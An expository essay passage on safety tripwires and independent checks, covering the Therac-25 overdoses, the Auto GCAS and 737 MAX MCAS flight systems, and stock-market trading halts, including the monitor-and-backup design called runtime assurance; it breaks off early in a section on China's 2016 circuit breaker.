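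Inside the room, the man had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He knew from his earlier treatments that this was wrong, and he was getting up to find help when the second burst hit. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio link was broken, so the operator didn't know he was hurt until he pounded on the door. A doctor suspected an electric shock. The hospital's physicist found the machine correctly calibrated, and staff treated other patients with it for the rest of the day. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to an area about a centimetre across. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died five months later.

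AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error, and the hospital began using it again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while setting up treatment for a man with skin cancer on his face, and the machine displayed "Malfunction 54" again. The intercom was working this time, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. She ran in to him, but he died three weeks later.

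The intercom probably prevented a second burst, but it could not save the patient, because the first did irreversible harm before anyone could have reacted. A person listening or watching could only have prevented repeat exposures. Preventing the first exposure required a check that acted within a fraction of a second.

### The eight-second window

The physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to reproduce the error. They found that the error depended on how fast she typed. Hager needed practice before he could trigger it at will, and an AECL engineer who tried the next day succeeded only after Hager told him to type faster.

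The fault was a race condition, an error that depends on the relative timing of two processes. The program stored the treatment mode and energy in a shared two-byte variable. One task read the first byte to position the turntable. A second task read the second byte to set up the beam, then took about eight seconds to adjust the magnets that bend it. The second task should have checked for edits throughout, but it stopped checking after the first of several short delays.

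If the operator changed the mode and returned the cursor to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and Leveson and Turner found no sign that the program checked the turntable's position against the beam settings. The centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before this happened, perhaps because operators needed long experience to type that quickly.

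### Why the display showed an underdose

The machine measured dose with ion chambers, which detect the electric charge that radiation frees in a gas. When the radiation is too intense, a chamber saturates and can no longer collect the extra charge, so its reading falls far below the true dose. The beam at Tyler was intense enough to saturate the machine's chambers. Hager's own chamber also saturated when he tried to measure the overdose, giving a first reading of about 804 rads. After he realised this and adjusted his equipment, he found that the dose was above 4,000 rads, while AECL measured 25,000.

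Saturation is an especially bad cause of missed overdoses because it makes the sensor least accurate when the radiation is most intense. The chambers could pass every test at ordinary levels, which is why the calibration check after the first Tyler accident did not reveal the problem to Hager.

The low reading was also misleading because the operator saw it beside the 202 units she had requested, which made the treatment look as if it had barely begun. A sample screen in Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety, shows a prescribed rate of 200 units a minute. At that rate, the machine would deliver one unit in the roughly 0.3 seconds it took to shut off the beam. If the Tyler treatment used a similar rate, even the false reading of 6 was too high for so short a burst.

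Another weakness of the chambers was that they were mounted on the turntable, so an error that put the turntable in the wrong position could also misplace these sensors. No chamber was in the beam when the turntable was in the position for lining up the patient.

### An alarm that operators learned to dismiss

The Therac-25 could respond to a fault with a "suspend" or a "pause". After a suspend, the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a pause, which many dose errors led to, the operator could resume treatment just by pressing the "P" key, up to five times in a row.

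Pauses were routine. Leveson reports that a therapist at another clinic saw an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all apparently underdoses. The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which were unrelated to patient safety. She had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Pressing "P" was reasonable given the display, which indicated that the patient still needed most of his dose.

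In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator pressed "P" four times because the display showed "no dose" after each attempt. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November, but if she had lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation. Canada's radiation regulator then asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three, so the Tyler operator could still fire the beam again.

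### The counter at Yakima

An accident in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987 had a different cause. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient, then gave the command to return it for treatment.

While the machine was getting ready, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a single-byte variable, and the program checked the turntable's position only if that variable was not zero. Because a byte can't hold a number higher than 255, the variable rolled over to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the command at that moment, and the beam came on at full energy with only the mirror in its path.

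The display showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P". The patient should have received 86 rads in total but may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He had terminal cancer, but he died in April from complications of the overdose.

AECL fixed the fault by setting the variable to a constant value instead of adding to it. But the check was still part of the program whose errors it had to catch, so it had little independence. By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, knew of at least two more software faults that might expose patients to unnecessary radiation.

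### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, wondered whether its Therac-20 had the same problem. Whenever a new class of students began using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that beginners edited prescriptions in unusual ways and that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses. The cause was the same software error that had killed two people in Tyler, but the Therac-20's separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

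The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a software fault, but only the Therac-20 had independent hardware to contain it, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment. The Therac-20's blown fuses are much better evidence than a clean safety record would be, because they show that the fault occurred and that the hardware stopped it.

The comparison is imperfect because the Therac-25 had a new accelerator design and a higher maximum energy, and the two machines' programs shared some routines but were not identical. Borger's evidence comes from one teaching centre, where beginners made mistakes that experienced staff would not, so it cannot show how often the fault arose in ordinary use. It also covers only the Tyler fault, not the counter at Yakima. These limits affect how often the hardware would have to act more than whether it would work, so the main conclusion probably holds.

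The same hardware also helped hide the fault, because the centre's staff had treated the blown fuses as a nuisance for as long as the centre had owned the machine. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, but any good record those routines had came from running with the interlocks in place. Removing a check because the main system has never hurt anyone is a problem in general, since the check may be the reason no one was hurt. Engineers can find out whether it is by investigating the cause of every trip before they decide the check is unnecessary.

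### Confidence in the analysis

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any remaining errors from the analysis. It estimated the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but justified neither figure. Nearly all of the risk lay in the possibility that the analysis was wrong, as with the accelerator estimates that Ord and colleagues examined.

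The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and its engineers said no. The physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads.

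After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected one of the three switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers could not make the switch fail, and the company admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. It redesigned the switch system anyway and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. That could be true only if the switch system had accounted for at least 99.999% of the risk, and AECL had not established that it played any part in the accident. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause, and an FDA official thought the cause was probably the fault that later appeared at Yakima.

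In December 1985, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff ruled out chemotherapy as the cause and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, the manufacturer, it sent back two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. The hospital's physicist later explained that they had not suspected an overdose because AECL had reported a large improvement in the machine's safety.

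A month after that reply, AECL staff told Hager they knew of no overdoses either, although the company knew about the one in Hamilton. Each hospital therefore believed its case was the only one, and AECL could cite the lack of known accidents as a reason to dismiss the next report.

Leveson (2017) says in her retrospective *The Therac-25* that every software-related accident she has studied followed a probabilistic risk assessment that had persuaded decision-makers the accident could not happen. Her sample consists of accidents, so it cannot show how often such assessments are right. She contrasts these assessments with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases decisions only on evidence that people can verify, such as measurements and tests. The Navy had lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme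 covered.

### Fixes that did not depend on the software

AECL had several chances to add an independent check before anyone died at Tyler. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, an electrical sensor that would measure the turntable's position without relying on the computer. The Canadian regulator asked for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked for the potentiometer in January 1986. AECL did not install one. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock to check the current from the electron gun, AECL called it redundant. The other users reasonably disagreed, because a safety backup is meant to duplicate existing protection in case it fails.

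After the 1987 Yakima accident, the FDA concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. One of its directors wrote that the agency could not find every way the program might fail, and that fixing the known faults gave no assurance about the rest. In February the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The FDA also required a hardware interlock on the turntable.

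The final plan, in July 1987, included a single-pulse shutdown circuit. The accelerator delivers radiation in rapid pulses, and the old system shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. The new circuit shut it off after one pulse above a fixed threshold, whatever the software was doing. It still relied on the ion chambers, but it only needed a reading above the threshold, so it might still trip during a huge overdose even if a chamber's reading was too low.

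AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler, which had not yet been installed, would have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima. If so, they would have protected against a fault that no one knew about when AECL planned them. The pulse circuit alone might not have been enough, because the turntable at Yakima was in a position that left no ion chamber in the beam. The final plan covered that case by blocking the beam whenever the turntable was in the mirror position or between positions. It also added the potentiometer and made all dose faults suspend treatment, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing one key. Some hospitals also fitted an ion chamber that did not move with the turntable.

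AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, another sidebar to the 1993 article, reports that the consultant found no way for the beam-spreading and energy-selection routines to go wrong, but that the code was too complex to give much confidence in that result. AECL therefore added interlocks independent of the computer for both functions, which was a much better use of an uncertain analysis than it had made in 1983.

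### What regulators and standards took from the case

When the accidents began, US law required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries from medical devices. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. The FDA also expanded its guidelines to cover software, and medical physicists began writing their own standards.

Leveson thinks the later follow-through was weak. She argues that nearly all standards for safety-critical software focus on whether a program meets its specification, although most software-related accidents come from a flawed specification rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. A standard that certifies software by itself also leaves out the surrounding hardware, which made the same errors harmless in the Therac-20.

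Leveson reports that engineers in medicine, aviation and nuclear power still often replace hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controls the interlocks they keep. Radiotherapy overdoses have also continued, and in some cases operators could not see the error messages or could not act on them.

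## Two aircraft systems that overrule the pilot, Auto GCAS and MCAS

A radiotherapy machine becomes safe when its beam is cut, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. A tripwire for an aircraft has to take over the controls, so a false trip can be dangerous. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has pulled US fighter aircraft out of dives that would probably have killed their pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, repeatedly forced down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners because of false sensor readings, and 346 people died.

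### A pull-up at the last moment

Many fighter pilots die by flying a working aircraft into the ground. They lose their sense of which way is up, concentrate on a target for too long, or pass out in a hard turn. Aviation specialists call this "controlled flight into terrain". It accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

Unlike a warning, Auto GCAS needs no response from the pilot, and it does not have to detect whether the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS and other navigation equipment, predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights. When the predicted recovery would no longer clear the ground by a set margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times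 the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known Auto GCAS recovery, which happened over Arizona on 5 May 2016. A student lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

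The instructor didn't know at first whether the system or the student had done it. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, they worked it out after the flight from a recording of the head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

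Crediting the system with a save therefore means judging what would have happened without it. The case for a save is strong here, because the student had not responded to any of the warnings and, by Shapiro's account, was less than four seconds from death. But he woke up in time to help, so it is not completely certain that he would have hit the ground.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

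The developers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.

2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack targets on the ground and fly in close formation without the system taking over.

3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last in Auto GCAS's order of priorities, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. Avoiding interference therefore also helps prevent collisions, because the system can prevent them only when it is on.

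Doing no harm comes first because aircraft are almost never in danger of hitting the ground, so a system that acts at random because of a fault will usually act on an aircraft that was safe. For example, a navigation fault could make the system roll an aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. The designers therefore gave up some protection by making Auto GCAS switch off when any equipment it depends on fails. They gave up more by keeping it off during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly to carry out the manoeuvre.

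To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured "time available", which is zero if a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A fly-up that begins with less time available than this is not considered a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

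This makes the tripwire much more reliable than it would be if it relied on its sensors alone. When Auto GCAS fires, it has predicted that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the pilot has not acted to avoid it, even though almost any alert pilot would have by then.

Pilots can interrupt a fly-up, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for very low flying. A disoriented pilot could use these options to defeat the protection, but Hobbs and colleagues found that being able to turn the system off made pilots trust it more.

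### An untrusted controller and a trusted backup

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance because it checks safety while the system is running and does not rely only on tests done beforehand. Auto GCAS uses a form of it known as the Simplex architecture, which has three main parts. The main controller does the normal work and can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network. A simpler backup controller is there only to keep the system safe. A monitor watches the system and switches to the backup early enough for the backup to succeed.

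The main controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because the safety argument does not depend on how it works. They can also replace it without verifying the monitor and backup again. In Auto GCAS, the main controller is the pilot, and the backup is the roll and pull-up.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the system inside the recoverable set, a smaller set of states from which the backup can keep it safe from then on.

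Let x be the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and let A be the set of allowed states, in which nothing has gone wrong yet. The recoverable set R contains every x from which the backup controller would keep the system inside A forever. The system lets the main controller act as long as the next state will still be in R, and otherwise switches to the backup.

### Braking before an obstacle

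Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its emergency brakes can slow it by 6 m/s every second, and they take 0.5 seconds to engage. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, the distance the car needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres

The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance that gives the car at least this much room. At 30 m/s, the monitor must start braking by the time the car is 90 metres away, while at 15 m/s braking could start as late as about 26 metres.

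An attentive driver who brakes gently, at 3 m/s², would start at least 150 metres from the obstacle, so the monitor would never interrupt. But if the emergency brakes could also manage no more than 3 m/s², the monitor would have to act at 165 metres, before an attentive driver might have started to brake, and it would often fire unnecessarily. A more powerful backup can act later, so it causes fewer false trips. An F-16 that can pull 5 g has the same advantage over a light aircraft.

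### Checking the backup plan while the system runs

The recoverable set for a car on a straight road can be written in one line of algebra, but for an aircraft among mountains it may be too complicated to work out in advance. A system can instead simulate the backup repeatedly from its current state as it runs. Auto GCAS does this when it predicts its recovery path.

A version known as black-box Simplex goes further and does not require anyone to prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe. It works as follows:

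1. The main controller proposes its next action.

2. The monitor simulates that action, followed by the backup taking over.

3. If the simulated path stays within the allowed states and ends somewhere known to be safe, the monitor permits the action and stores the plan.

4. If not, the monitor rejects the action and carries out the plan it stored on the previous step.

A system that starts with a safe plan will always have one, because it never takes a step that would leave it without one. Suppose the monitor in the car runs ten times a second. At 95 metres, the next step would take the car to 92 metres, where it could still stop, so the monitor allows the step. At 92 metres, the next step would take the car to 89, which is too close to stop, so it brakes now. A poor backup controller would make the monitor intervene more often, but it would not cause a crash, because the monitor never relies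 on a plan it hasn't checked.

The plan has to end in a state that the vehicle can safely maintain indefinitely. A car can stop, but an aeroplane might need to fly in a circle.

All of this depends on the model and the sensors being right. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at 90 metres hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s. If the brakes work but the distance sensor reads 10 metres too high, the car hits it at about 11 m/s. In both cases the proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes better brakes or a more accurate sensor than the car has. Designers can allow for errors by adding a margin, but this causes more false trips. Simulations also check a path only at separate points in time, and their predictions get less accurate further into the future.

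Stored maps are a particular weakness of Auto GCAS. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that nearly all the serious defects first found in military versions involved inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data.

### The record on the F-16

Engineers had a working system by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of a study of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the work and found that the study had counted accidents without including the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. Shapiro reports that when Mapes added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

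The later test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those fly-ups were representative of real emergencies, the true failure rate would probably be below about 1 in 560. They may not be representative, because test crews fly planned manoeuvres with well-maintained equipment. The result is also little help in estimating how often the system would activate when it wasn't needed.

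The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in terrain crashes in the last two months of that year, while the work was just beginning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the system saved two others within its first four months. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with 12 saves involving 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 saves and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, but Lockheed Martin's refers to June 2019 as a future date, so the current total may well be higher. The Air Force originally expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service.

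These counts come from organisations that built or bought the system, and counting a save means judging what the pilot would have done. A fall in the crash rate is better evidence because nobody has to judge individual cases. LeClair and colleagues say that Auto GCAS has significantly reduced the rate of terrain crashes in military fighters, where warnings alone had not been enough.

The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. That figure excludes other crashes, such as those caused by engine failure or by collisions with other aircraft, which a separate system addresses. Auto GCAS also can't help if the pilot has turned it off or its equipment has failed. It is inactive during landings, so it might not have saved one of the two pilots killed in late 2014, who had become disoriented on a landing approach.

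### False trips in civil aircraft

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) estimates that ground collision avoidance could also save nearly 100 lives a year in US general aviation, which is mostly small personal aircraft. Many of these aircraft could use their existing autopilots, but certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so the system has to act earlier than it would in a fighter. LeClair and colleagues think this limit is less of a problem than it first appeared, because a system that can also escape by turning left or right doesn't need to pull as hard.

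LeClair and colleagues found in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that pilots often ignore or disable existing warning systems because false alarms are common. The current standard for these warnings is part of the problem. In test flights of an automatic system, no activation counted as unnecessary under the standard, although the test pilots were sure that some were.

The proposed limit on unnecessary activations is one per 1,000 flight hours for aircraft cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain, and one per ten hours for aircraft flying continuously at the minimum permitted clearance. Both limits are targets. The test flights totaled only 61.3 hours, far too few to show whether a system could meet the stricter one.

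Hook and colleagues tested a NASA system designed for light aircraft in over 60,000 simulated emergencies, and it prevented a crash in 98.45% of them. They then ran it on tracking data from more than 8,000 real Cessna 172 flights near Van Nuys airport in California, totalling over 3,000 hours. It would have activated unnecessarily on 34.05% of the flights, or nearly one affected flight for every hour flown. Most of these activations were near airports, where pilots practise landings and fly close to the ground on purpose, and a few came from errors in the tracking data. Even so, few pilots would leave on a system that activated unnecessarily this often.

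In the simulations, an imperfect model also made the system less effective. The system predicted left turns less accurately than other manoeuvres, and climbing left turns prevented 96.61% of crashes, compared with 98.78% for climbing right turns.

To decide whether a system is worth having, LeClair and colleagues use a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (crashes it could not prevent + crashes it tried and failed to prevent + crashes it caused) / crashes without it

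Suppose 100 crashes would happen without the system. With it, 25 happen: 20 that it was never designed to prevent, 2 in which it fails and 3 that it causes. The ratio is 0.25, and any value below one is an improvement. If all the crashes are equally deadly, the system prevents three-quarters of the deaths.

LeClair and colleagues nevertheless want a stricter limit on crashes the system causes than on those it fails to prevent. They propose limiting activations that could lead to a collision to one per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 elsewhere. They also want the system to send its commands through an independent autopilot that limits how sharply the aircraft can respond, so that the pilot has time to disconnect it. One of their reasons is the 737 MAX, which showed that developers need to check whether a safety system can cause an emergency, as well as prove that it works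 in one.

### How MCAS brought down two airliners

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. This mattered at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because the wing stalls and loses lift if that angle gets too large. Boeing added MCAS to counter the tendency by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

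MCAS was meant to improve the aircraft's handling and was not a last-resort safety system like Auto GCAS. But it worked like a tripwire, because it moved the controls when a reading passed a threshold, whatever the pilots were doing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), drawing on the preliminary accident reports. MCAS could act when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above the threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

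The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that MCAS was relying on a single faulty sensor when Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight. After the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected the movement, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They lowered the flaps, which stopped MCAS for nearly two minutes, but then raised them. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement but did not fully correct the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

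On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and turned off its electric motor with two cutout switches. When the captain turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. Their success does not show that Boeing could rely on every crew to do the same.

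After the crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The changes did not prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still tilted, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. The flight data suggest that the electric motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

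### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the resulting movement and correct it quickly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume a response within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

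Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this movement. In the accidents, the same fault also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The pilots had to deal with all of these at once and work out which mattered most. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how the combination of alerts would affect them.

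The Lion Air pilots also did not know that MCAS existed. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, the Indonesian investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned it. The pilots could feel the nose going down, but they had no reason to connect this with MCAS.

### Where the two designs differ

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first delivered |
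|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Position and motion, compared with a terrain map | Angle of attack from one sensor |
| If an input is faulty | Stands down if it detects the fault | Acted on the false reading |
| When it acts | After an alert pilot would have acted | When the reading passed a threshold, with the autopilot off and flaps up |
| Response | A roll and pull-up, which end when the path is clear | Nose-down movement of up to about ten seconds, repeated if the reading stayed high |
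| How pilots can stop it | Interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off | Wheel switches, which stopped it briefly, or cutout switches, which also disabled electric control of the stabiliser |
| What pilots knew | Training and cockpit displays covered it | Manuals and training left it out |

The most obvious difference between the two systems is how they handle bad data. Auto GCAS stops intervening. Boeing could have had MCAS compare its two sensors and do the same when they disagreed, leaving the pilots to fly without its help. Comparing two readings doesn't always show which is wrong, but MCAS could have shut off without that information. This would have been a small loss, because MCAS only improves handling in unusual conditions.

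The systems also differ in how they use the pilot's behaviour. Auto GCAS activates only after the pilot has failed to do something any alert pilot would do, whereas MCAS activated while pilots were awake and pulling the other way. The Lion Air crew corrected it more than 20 times, which was good evidence that the sensor reading was wrong. But each correction only delayed the next activation by five seconds. Limiting MCAS to one activation per high reading would have made the sensor fault far easier to survive.

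Pilots could override both systems, but on the 737 MAX they first had to diagnose the problem quickly and correctly while several alarms were going off. The Ethiopian crew apparently found the right switches, but their aircraft was still badly out of balance. If a false trip can cause a disaster, the override has to undo the harm as well as stop the system from adding to it.

Boeing's revised software takes readings from both sensors, as Air101 (2019) reported while the aircraft was still grounded. Two sensors of the same type can still fail together, for example if both ice up, but a single broken sensor should no longer be enough to trigger MCAS wrongly. For the 737 MAX and all other large US-certified airliners, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a fault might set off before assuming that pilots would respond correctly.

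## Stock market trading halts

When the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, falls 7% below its previous close, every US stock exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. This market-wide circuit breaker applies whether people are selling because of a war, a pandemic or a false rumour.

Unlike the other agents described so far, traders know the threshold and can watch the index approach it. Some may sell early in case a halt stops them from selling later, so this kind of tripwire can change behaviour before it is triggered.

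### Why the traders' reasons do not matter

Exchanges want people to be able to find someone to trade with at a price that reflects the available information. A fall in the index is only a proxy for the loss of that ability, since bad news may have made the shares worth less.

A fall in prices can also cause further falls. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices drop, which pushes prices down further and can force other borrowers to sell. Other people sell because they expect everyone else to. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this to a bank run. Each seller may be reasoning correctly about their own interests, so a market could collapse even if the exchange examined every trader's reasons and found nothing wrong with them.

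A halt gives buyers time to arrive and everyone time to find out what has happened. The stated purpose of the first American scheme, as quoted by the US stock exchange IEX, was to let more information reach traders and give them a better chance to assess it.

### How the US rule developed

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that exchanges should plan trading halts in advance, because the alternative was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". In 1988 the exchanges agreed to stop trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points (then about 12%) and for two hours if it fell 400 points (19%). The quotation and the history of the rule come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

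Because the thresholds were in points, they shrank in percentage terms as the Dow rose. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but by October a fall of 350 points was only 4.54%. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell that far by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped until 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points, which closed the market for the day.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, judged that the thresholds were much too low. The Dow had fallen by 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little evidence that the market was running out of buyers, so the first US halt was probably a false trip. Many people in the industry also thought that the second threshold had added to the selling, because it was close to the first and would end trading for the day. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’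 for Stock Trading* reports that concern about panic selling led to the wider 1998 thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

The exchanges adopted the current rule in 2012, and the SEC made it permanent in a March 2022 order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The rule measures falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. All times are Eastern.

| Fall | From 9:30 a.m. until just before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the close |
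|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so an index that hovers around a 7% drop does not halt trading repeatedly.

### The five-second pause of 2010

The exchanges lowered the thresholds in 2012 because of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the Dow fell about 9%, and it rebounded within minutes. The fall did not reach the 10% threshold, and under the rule at the time even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30.

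A different check did halt trading in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. At about 2:45, after the price had dropped 5% very quickly, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

The timing suggests that the pause helped. Five seconds is too short for a person to read the news, but long enough for trading programs to place new buy orders. The fast recovery suggests that prices fell because the market was briefly short of buyers, not because investors had learned bad news about American companies.

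However, this was a single event, and nobody knows what the price would have done without the pause. A check that fires only after an extreme fall will sometimes fire near the bottom by chance, and it will then appear to have caused the recovery. The pause did not protect individual shares. About 14% of securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 price, some of them to one cent, and many of the worst trades took place after the futures had started to recover. The episode also cannot show that longer halts at well-known thresholds work, because a fall this fast gave people little time to sell ahead of the pause.

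### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. It used the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in the index in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

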